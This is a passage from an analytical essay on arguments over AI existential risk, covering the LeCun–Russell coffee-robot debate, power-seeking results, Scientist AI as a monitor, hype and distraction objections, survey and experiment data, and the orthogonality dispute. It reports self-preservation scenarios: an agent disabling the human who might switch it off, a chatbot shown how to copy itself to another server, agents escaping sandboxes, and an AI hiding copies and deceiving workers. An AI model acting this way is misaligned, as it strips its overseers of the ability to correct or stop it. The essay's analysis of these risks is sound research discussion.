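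Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a later discussion on the Alignment Forum, complained that Pinker had debated the subject for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. The complaint is mostly fair. Pinker discusses machines with the wrong goals but doesn't explain why such a machine would let anyone correct it.

Proponents also use the language of instinct. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), Hinton summed up one experiment with "They want to survive like we do." In that experiment, researchers told a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email saying that it would be replaced because the company no longer wanted to do this, and describing how it might copy itself to another server. When the magazine's writer asked Hinton whether Anthropic's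 chatbot Claude had a survival instinct, he switched to the argument about subgoals. A critic who attributes the instinct version to Hinton can still quote him accurately.

### Fetching the coffee

When LeCun shared the Terminator article on Facebook, several researchers argued about it in the comments. Ben Pace later copied the thread into a post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter, Elliot Olds, began by pointing out that the article had missed instrumental convergence, and said he had never seen LeCun address it directly.

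Russell then gave an example using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to maximize its reward. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the agent earns the most reward by pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

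Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, failing is worth 0, and the human will switch the agent off with probability 0.1. If the agent leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it presses the button, nobody can stop it and the reward is 1. Reducing the probability of being switched off to 0.001 raises the expected reward of leaving the human alone to 0.999, which is still less than 1.

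LeCun's remedy is to put a safeguard into the objective. If the agent receives a penalty *c* for disabling the human, pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*. The agent then does better by leaving the human alone when *c* is above 0.1, and the two options are equal at exactly 0.1. The table shows this case and some variations, all with invented numbers.

| What the agent does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
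| Leaves the human alone | 0.9 |
| Disables the human, no penalty | 1 |
| Disables the human, penalty of 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Disables the human, penalty of 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Disables the human, no penalty, but a 30% chance that other people stop it | 0.7 |
| Locks the kitchen door, which carries no penalty | 1 |

So Russell is right about his model, and LeCun is right that a small change to the objective reverses the result. Choosing that change is difficult because the penalty has to exceed the probability of a switch-off multiplied by the reward at stake. If an agent expects a lifetime reward of 1,000 and has a 10% chance of losing all of it, the penalty must exceed 100, so a penalty of 0.2 would make no practical difference.

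Even an enormous penalty wouldn't stop the agent from locking the door. A penalty for anything that makes people less likely to switch the agent off would cover locking the door, but it would also apply to making good coffee, because people rarely switch off a machine that works well.

### LeCun's replies

Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun first restated the argument, accurately, as the claim that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead and so will develop self-preservation as a subgoal. He then gave five replies:

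1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards.
3. Only someone rather incompetent would leave no way to add new terms to the objective when unexpected problems appear.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people could attack its hardware. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
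5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing power.

None of these replies involves malice. The first is true of Russell's model, where the agent has nothing left to gain after one cup, but a robot that serves coffee every day always has another cup to deliver. The second and third are about whether developers would install safeguards, and the last two are about whether the machine would succeed without them. LeCun does not deny that a goal can create a reason for self-preservation, but he thinks competent people would prevent it from mattering.

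LeCun was also annoyed that Russell had told Vanity Fair that LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained this to him in very simple terms. LeCun said Russell had called him stupid, but the passage he quoted doesn't contain that word. Russell did overstate the argument, though. He said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, but a machine whose goal is to switch itself off at midnight has no reason to keep running after that. Bostrom made the claim only for a wide range of goals.

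Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the best solution. He argued that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate, and they could also build robots to protect themselves. A robot powerful enough to ignore these risks would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and compared this to denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He added that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Zador's point about retaliation holds in the table, where a 30% chance of intervention is enough to deter the agent. His force field, like the locked door, spares the human's life but leaves people unable to stop the machine.

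After Russell wrote that the dangerous behaviour has nothing to do with emotions of survival or power, LeCun returned to the old paraphrase. He replied as though Russell had argued that "emotions of survival etc" inevitably lead to dangerous behaviour, and said that this argument misses the point. In the same comment, he also objected to the actual premise. He said that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do, and asked why else orangutans don't try to dominate. It's a fair question, but the example is weak, because a solitary animal may have little to gain from ruling others.

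### Brakes and clickthroughs

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build a coffee robot capable of killing people and not teach it that coffee isn't worth a life. Richard Mallah replied that there are too many such caveats to write them all down, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell said people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, such as social media systems that maximise clicks.

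LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He considered such corrections normal, since societies change their laws when companies find loopholes, and he thought a machine should be easier to change because engineers can modify its objective directly. Russell took the same facts as proof of his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example partly supports each of them. Facebook corrected the objective, but only after using it on a very large number of people, and the system could not resist the change.

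Towards the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a bad objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable". Instrumental convergence is meant to explain the "somehow", since Bostrom's list of useful means includes keeping the same final goals. A developer who plans to fix mistakes later is relying on the agent not to resist the change.

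The remaining dispute is whether people can specify safeguards that cover the cases that matter, and whether a system will learn them. LeCun can still object that if developers can manage both, the coffee example describes only a machine that no competent company would release. Bengio concluded that it wasn't clear they could, though he thought it reasonable to hope so. He also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not. With eight billion people at stake, a 0.1% chance of failure means eight million expected deaths, so two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

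*Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (The Next Web, 2019) first presents the question as whether AI would "rise up and murder us all". It later explains that the debate was about instrumental convergence and prints the coffee example, but by then readers already have a robot uprising in mind.

### When the incentive arises

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, was trying to prove results about instrumental convergence in 2019 and wished he had finished in time for the debate. He later reviewed the debate and called it "really, really confused". He often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but he wouldn't recommend the thread to newcomers.

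Turner's main criticism applies to both sides. Russell had shown that an incentive to disable the human exists in one model, and Zador had described situations in which it doesn't. Turner says they should have settled on one environment, stated what kinds of objective they thought the agent might have, and then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be the best strategy. Suppose an agent can bring about any of nine outcomes while it is running, but only one other if someone switches it off. If its objective is equally likely to rank any of the ten highest, avoiding shutdown is the best strategy nine times out of ten. But developers don't pick objectives at random, and Turner credits Zador and LeCun with pointing out that people need not choose one that rewards gaining power.

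He also found a logical error in the article's subtitle, which says that AI never needed to evolve and so didn't develop a survival instinct. Even if evolution always produces such an instinct, something else might produce one too.

Turner later warned that his own review treats rewards as if they specified an agent's goals. He now thinks this is a mistake, because rewards change a system during training but don't define what it wants. In the coffee example, rewarding a robot for coffee may not produce one that cares only about coffee, so it may not learn Russell's best solution. Penalising it for disabling people also may not stop it from doing so in situations unlike its training. The table shows which action earns the most reward, but a trained system might choose a different one.

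### Whether AI should have goals at all

By 2026 Bengio was no longer a mediator. In an open letter published in Transformer that October, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had long minimised colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe. He now proposes a system called Scientist AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that it would give truthful answers and have no goals of its own. He presented it in February at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) summarises it as a system that predicts the world without goals or intentions, and compares it to the laws of physics.

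The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces a response it attributes to LeCun. In it, he rejects the whole premise because he doesn't think any system can do anything useful without an objective. He agrees with Bengio that large language models are unsafe, but for the opposite reason, that they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants systems built so that they can only fulfil the goals people give them, within safety guardrails.

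LeCun says Bengio worries that goals would give AI "drives and desires". This is milder than the alpha males comparison, but it also shifts the argument toward instinct. In *AI Scientists*, Bengio instead argues that a system with the goal of curing cancer would invent subgoals, which he expects to include avoiding being turned off. LeCun's guardrails are still a relevant answer, because the subgoals wouldn't matter if the system really could not produce an action that broke a guardrail.

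LeCun's claim that useful systems need objectives is harder to assess, partly because he and Bengio seem to use the word differently. Bengio's system would have an objective during training, and he told 80,000 Hours that making AI honest requires changing that objective. But the finished system would have no preference about what happens in the world. A weather forecast is useful without having such a preference, so in this sense LeCun's claim is too strong. LeCun could reply that customers want systems that act, and a system that only predicts won't book a flight or run a laboratory. Bengio partly accepts this. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he proposes using the predictor to monitor systems that do have goals, and suggests that it may eventually lead to safe agents.

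The two men therefore disagree less about whether any AI should have goals than about what should keep a system with goals in check. Bengio wants a separate predictor that has no stake in the outcome, while LeCun wants guardrails inside the system. LeCun told TIME that making a superintelligent system safe is a complicated engineering problem that nobody has begun to solve, because there isn't yet a good design for such a system. He also acknowledged that someone would have to design the guardrails, and he compared that work to making laws. Mallah raised the same problem in 2019, when he said there were too many caveats to write down.

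LeCun has not become more worried, and said in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run software they don't fully trust. This is the same kind of explanation as a car without brakes, and better sandboxes might well have prevented the incidents. But a leak explains only how an agent was able to get out, not why it did, which could simply be that it was trying to finish a task.

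## Objections from timing, motives and distraction

LeCun's better replies are about what a machine would do and whether people could stop it. Critics in newspapers and magazines more often argue that superintelligence is far off, that the people warning about it stand to gain, or that the warnings take attention from harms AI already causes. Any of these claims could be true even if every premise of the argument were correct. They may still affect how much to do about the risk and whom to trust about it.

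### A poll about dates

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, had a professional society of AI researchers send an anonymous poll to 193 of its fellows, most of whom had done at least ten years of important work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll had one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

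| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni wrote about the poll in an MIT Technology Review article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence, not whether they thought it was a threat. He drew a conclusion about the threat from their answers by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

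The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They quote Bostrom's statement that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is close. Russell had taken the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so by Etzioni's reasoning he saw no threat. They also cite a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, which Bostrom had used. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be either "on balance bad" for humanity or an existential catastrophe. The survey is better evidence than Etzioni's of what researchers feared, although this figure combines two very different fears.

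Dafoe, who was an associate of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Russell compared the two surveys more fully. According to the institute, they found similar results, so the dispute was mainly about what the answers meant. Dafoe and Russell joked that the same answers would have supported a headline saying that three-quarters of experts consider superintelligence inevitable. That headline would also have been wrong, because expecting something is not the same as thinking it inevitable, and 113 fellows never answered.

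Dafoe and Russell also replied partly as though Etzioni had denied the risk, which he doesn't seem to have done. They warned against saying that a powerful technology "entails no risks", and recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But only a quarter of Etzioni's respondents said "never". Etzioni objected to the urgency of the worry, and Inverse reported that he thought it reasonable on a scale of 50 to 100 years. He later apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

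The poll bears on Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build the relevant systems by 2070. The 20 fellows who said "never" presumably doubted it, although Carlsmith's systems are less capable than a superintelligence and might arrive sooner. The views of the other 54 are less clear, because "more than 25 years" could mean 26 years or 300.

The poll can also help in judging how urgent the work is, but only with an estimate of how long it will take. A town that expects its reservoir to run dry in 30 years can put off building a new one if construction takes five years, but not if it takes 35. Etzioni didn't ask the fellows how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligence.

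Etzioni later proposed warning signs by which people might know when to start worrying. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists them. They include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and machines that pass limited versions of the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass as human in conversation. Etzioni thought it would be too late by the time a machine passed the full test. Other critics of the extinction argument wrote in 2023 that some systems could already pass it for the length of a phone call. Etzioni may have meant a longer conversation, but waiting for warning signs only works if people agree on when they have seen one.

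In 2016, Dafoe and Russell wrote that, to their knowledge, none of the prominent figures who had pointed to the risk, from Alan Turing onwards, had called superintelligence imminent. Some proponents now do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. An objection about timing bears directly on claims like these, but Etzioni's poll can't support one, because it shows what the fellows thought six years before ChatGPT.

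A cruder objection is that people have always predicted the end of the world. Marc Hyden makes it in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), which begins with the apocalypse that the Mayan calendar supposedly set for December 2012. A record of false alarms is a decent reason to distrust someone who predicts a date without giving reasons, but it is weak evidence about an argument with stated premises. The record is also skewed, because anyone alive to check it will find that every past prediction of extinction failed.

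### Hype, capture and cults

The charge that the warnings are hype has become more specific as AI companies have grown. In September 2026, GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public while spending enormous sums on data centres. It argued that talk of all-powerful models excites investors, and that talk of slowing down suits companies struggling to finance and build those data centres fast enough. It also acknowledged that the executives had "some legitimate concern".

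David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks AI companies want rules that suit them, which economists call regulatory capture. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that simple rules could include thresholds to protect startups. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* (2026) similarly argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with the regulation Anthropic's chief executive wants.

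Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compares the belief to a religion. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) quotes him calling it "a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and says it dominates the AI labs. He also objects to the argument itself, saying the prophecies have "no rooting in a technical reality", but in the passage quoted he doesn't say which premise is wrong.

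It is hard to accuse the same people of both fraud and cultism, because frauds don't believe their own warnings and cultists do. David Karpf, who writes a newsletter on technology and politics, recognised this. Two days after Coxon resigned, he wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that "this isn't just marketing hype" and that the people giving the warnings mean them. But he doesn't think anyone else should believe them. He says that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking that he likens to Scientology, and that they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He adds that the warnings promote the industry whatever their purpose. Like some of the people he calls ideologues, Karpf nevertheless wants to slow the industry down, which he would do by opposing new data centres.

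Motive matters most when someone asks to be believed. If an estate agent says a house has no damp, the buyer should remember that she earns a commission. But if she hands over a surveyor's readings, the buyer can have them checked, and the commission matters much less. Coxon and Hubinger were asking for trust. Newspapers reported their posts because both men had worked inside Anthropic, and readers can't see what they saw there. It is reasonable to ask what such people stand to gain, and whether they already believed in the danger before they took the job. Bostrom and Russell set out steps that a reader can check, such as the calculation of the coffee robot's expected reward, which gives the same result whoever does it.

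Readers can only partly check a probability estimate. They can follow Carlsmith's multiplication, but the 40% he gives for a premise is partly a personal judgement, and Karpf's point about a community that talks itself into things applies to such judgements. It applies less well to people such as Hinton, who became worried after a career spent building the technology.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes a similar distinction for organisations that receive warnings. He recalls the engineers who argued in 1986 that the space shuttle Challenger was unsafe to launch in freezing weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, their own managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price thinks good procedures filter out attacks on a whistleblower's character unless the attacks bear on "the credibility of the advice". He also argues more generally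 that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He criticises the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 likened talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and said that it helped technology companies.

Price admits that the Challenger engineers had a clearer claim to expertise, because they had designed the part that failed. His principle also works only if people have some reason to trust the claimed probability. Otherwise, anyone could demand attention by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but a critic like Karpf regards those numbers as the product of an ideology. People still have to judge whether the experts are credible before accepting weaker evidence from them.

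In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged companies and the government to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field and could slow down whenever they liked. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post.

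This is a poor test, because a company that was truly afraid might still refuse to slow down alone if it expected a less careful rival to catch up. In the same post, Sacks wrote that slowing down would be good business, since customers want predictable models and a serious cyberattack could bring expensive lawsuits. He can therefore attribute either choice to self-interest. Amodei has since written, in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to make it more secure and better aligned. Sacks could see that delay as responsible or as sensible marketing, but neither reading would be evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence.

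Critics have interests too. Sankar's company sells AI, and its customers would have to follow any new rules. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that industries such as tobacco and energy usually played down their dangers, which makes exaggerating the danger an odd strategy. It could still help AI companies, because saying that AI could end the world also implies that it is powerful, whereas saying that cigarettes cause lung cancer doesn't make them more appealing.

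Hype also can't explain where the argument came from. Dafoe and Russell trace the problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who stated it clearly in 1960, long before companies sold chatbots. Commercial interest may well explain why some executives repeat the argument and why it gets so much publicity.

### Limited attention

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026) that the warnings did harm by helping to speed up AI, although most of the people behind them meant well and wanted to slow it down. He says their announcements that human-level AI was near gave the companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation.

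The distraction argument usually holds that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Jack Stilgoe of University College London says that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" will "lose sight of where the real power lies". Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complains that the press covers software doomsday but misses the deadlier story that the regulators meant to protect the public no longer work.

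Most people who make this argument don't explain how the distraction happens. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, did so in July 2023. Three of them are academics in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have only so much money, and researchers can think about only so many problems.
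2. People take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society tends to look at the same thing.
3. Extinction is so terrible in theory that making it a global priority would pull attention and money towards it.
4. Rules written to prevent it may suit other problems badly. Limiting the open release of AI models, for example, might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies to dominate.

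Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritizing extinction risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, but that prioritizing known harms does not make it harder to prevent extinction.

Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Richards and colleagues had already answered that in the first step of their argument, which is that attention is limited. A better reply to them is that limited attention doesn't determine which subject loses out. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month, ten of them about AI, and all ten about present harms. After a year of extinction warnings, it runs 40 stories about AI, 20 on extinction and 20 on present harms. The share of AI stories about present harms has halved, but their number has doubled, because the added AI stories replaced stories on other subjects, such as football or trains. The two concerns may have to compete, however,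 in a parliament with time for only one AI bill.

The asymmetry is also doubtful as it stands. If a company has ten safety testers and they all look for biased answers, none of them is checking whether the model would resist being switched off. To defend the asymmetry, Richards and colleagues would need to show that work on present harms also reduces the risk of extinction. They think it often does, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues at greater length that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If that is right, some of the same work serves both causes, and the two sides have less to disagree about.

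### Priority and denial

The distraction argument is compatible with the risk being real, though it is easily mistaken for a denial. Swoboda and colleagues list it among popular arguments "against AI existential risk", but the conclusion of their formal version is only that the discussion distracts from real harms today. Richards and colleagues say outright that extinction through rogue AI is "not an impossibility" and that research on it should continue, but they object to ranking it alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, summarises its experts as thinking that stories of superintelligence are important but may distract from the pressing issues of the day.

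Critics like these don't rule out extinction, so a proponent who replies that ruling it out is reckless has misread them. The mistake is more understandable with Nature, whose editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks", which can be read as dismissing the risk of extinction.

Richards and colleagues' ranking of problems depends on how likely they think extinction is, so a proponent can fairly ask them for an estimate. They call it "extremely unlikely" and compare the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They are right to reject that reasoning, since an infinite loss would outweigh everything else at any probability above zero, but proponents don't need it. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, and it would make sense to put many other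 problems first, whereas a one-in-a-hundred chance means 80 million. Richards and colleagues don't give a number, and the disagreement about priorities can't really be settled without one.

### What headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group that saw no headlines, each person saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject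 but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the changes should be negative. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for the number of comparisons. This is roughly the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

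| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from the one the distraction argument predicts, though only one of those six is statistically convincing. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, has a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

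This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. The paper's title is more strongly worded than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was even more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

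The method also makes distraction hard to detect. Someone who has stopped thinking about biased hiring software, and wouldn't bring it up herself, may still call it a serious problem when asked about it in a survey. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

The experiments provide even less evidence about institutions, which are the main concern of Richards and colleagues. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure how lawmakers spend their time, which projects get grants or which experts get invited to hearings. A minister could be just as concerned about biased software as before and still devote the year's only AI bill to catastrophic risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves the question of funding and regulatory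 attention open.

### Three arguments written out

Swoboda and colleagues took three arguments that circulate mainly in the press and wrote each one out as premises and a conclusion. One of the group, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI existential risk. His affiliation is a reason to read the paper carefully, but it lays out all its reasoning for readers to check.

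They give the distraction argument two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame the discussion around the future, and turns lawmakers' attention towards future systems. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

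Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Even if all four effects were real, they argue, attention isn't always zero-sum. They grant that some trade-offs may exist, since removing bias from training data might not help prevent extinction. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported".

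This is fair to many newspaper versions, but the four effects leave out limited attention itself, which is central to the version by Richards and colleagues. Their evidence on politics is also thin, and all of it dates from 2024 or earlier. One governor's veto doesn't show how legislatures behave in general, let alone how they have behaved since Coxon's resignation.

The second argument, from human frailty, starts from the observation that AI is dangerous mainly because people are careless, greedy or gullible. It runs as follows:

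1. AI can threaten our existence only in combination with human failings.
2. If so, reducing those failings will reduce the risk.
3. There are already good reasons to reduce them.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues find the last step the weakest, because working out which failings matter most may require studying the scenarios that the argument sets aside. They also question the first step, since several teams might each act sensibly and together produce something dangerous. A defender can call that a failure to coordinate, and so a human failing, but if everything that goes wrong with a technology counts as a human failing, the first step is true of every technology and isn't specific to AI. They conclude that the argument contains an important truth but doesn't establish what it sets out to show. Most proponents of the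 existential risk argument would accept the first step anyway. An important part of Carlsmith's argument, for example, is that companies build unsafe systems because they are in a hurry.

The third argument is that humanity will have several chances to stop before a superintelligence could destroy it. People could decline to build one, refuse to automate the whole economy, keep the system away from weapons or switch it off. Pinker's short version is "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?", though he has since said that AI could pose an existential risk through misuse. Richards and colleagues give the most detailed version. They argue that an AI needs people to mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations, so it would have every reason to keep us alive until machines could do all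 of that. They expect this to take a long time.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the premise that reaching a checkpoint gives people a real chance to intervene. They argue that a superintelligence, once it exists, could make money on the markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and hide copies of itself. This doesn't fully answer Richards and colleagues. Planning skill alone doesn't give an AI a chip factory, and an AI that hires or deceives workers still needs them. But this dependence protects people only from being killed. An AI could rely on human labour for decades while making all the important decisions, and most proponents also count humanity's permanent loss of power as an existential catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues don't pursue this because they limit the term to extinction.

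They see more promise in the checkpoint that comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. So do many proponents, since halting development would mean stopping there. To use this checkpoint, people must recognise a dangerous system in advance, while developers still understand little of how their models work, and then agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs in 2023 to pause their largest experiments for six months, none did. Anthropic's recent delay shows that a company will sometimes wait a few weeks on its own, but the checkpoint works only if every capable developer waits for as long as the danger lasts.

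## Criticisms of the premises themselves

Critics can call the argument a distraction or a sales pitch without disputing its premises. A smaller group, mostly philosophers, has looked for a premise that fails. Several of them still think the risk deserves study, and Grace collected her objections while preparing pages for AI Impacts on the arguments for and against existential risk from AI.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

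Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but no single reading makes both true. In the first premise, the word means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. Similarly, "bats sleep in caves" and "cricketers hit balls with bats" don't imply that cricketers hit balls with something that sleeps in caves, because "bats" means something different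 in each sentence.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises refer to general intelligence, the second looks false. People can reflect on their goals and change them, and someone whose parents raised him to count grains of sand could decide to do something else. A mind that greatly outperformed us at everything should be able to do the same.

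If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs such as AlphaZero already play chess and Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they process nothing beyond the board. To be dangerous, a program would have to take into account things outside the game, such as its electricity supply and the people who might cut it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could do this would not also ask whether winning at Go matters. On the standard picture, they say, a vastly improved Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not that killing all humans has negative utility. They find this distinction arbitrary.

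Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider both thoughts but would accept only the first. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. To a program that values only Go victories, "negative utility" means fewer victories. If killing everyone would not reduce its victories, the second thought is false too, and a more intelligent program would be more likely to reject it.

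Reflection on goals works in a similar way. Suppose something prompts a machine that maximises paperclips to ask whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its current goal nearly always leads to more. Häggström gives an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine takes up conservation, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine would then rewrite its goal at once, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

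One of Müller and Cannon's examples fits this reply better than it fits their criticism. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier following orders, and general intelligence to an army general who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general takes a much wider view than the soldier, but the example gives her no reason to question the goal of winning the war.

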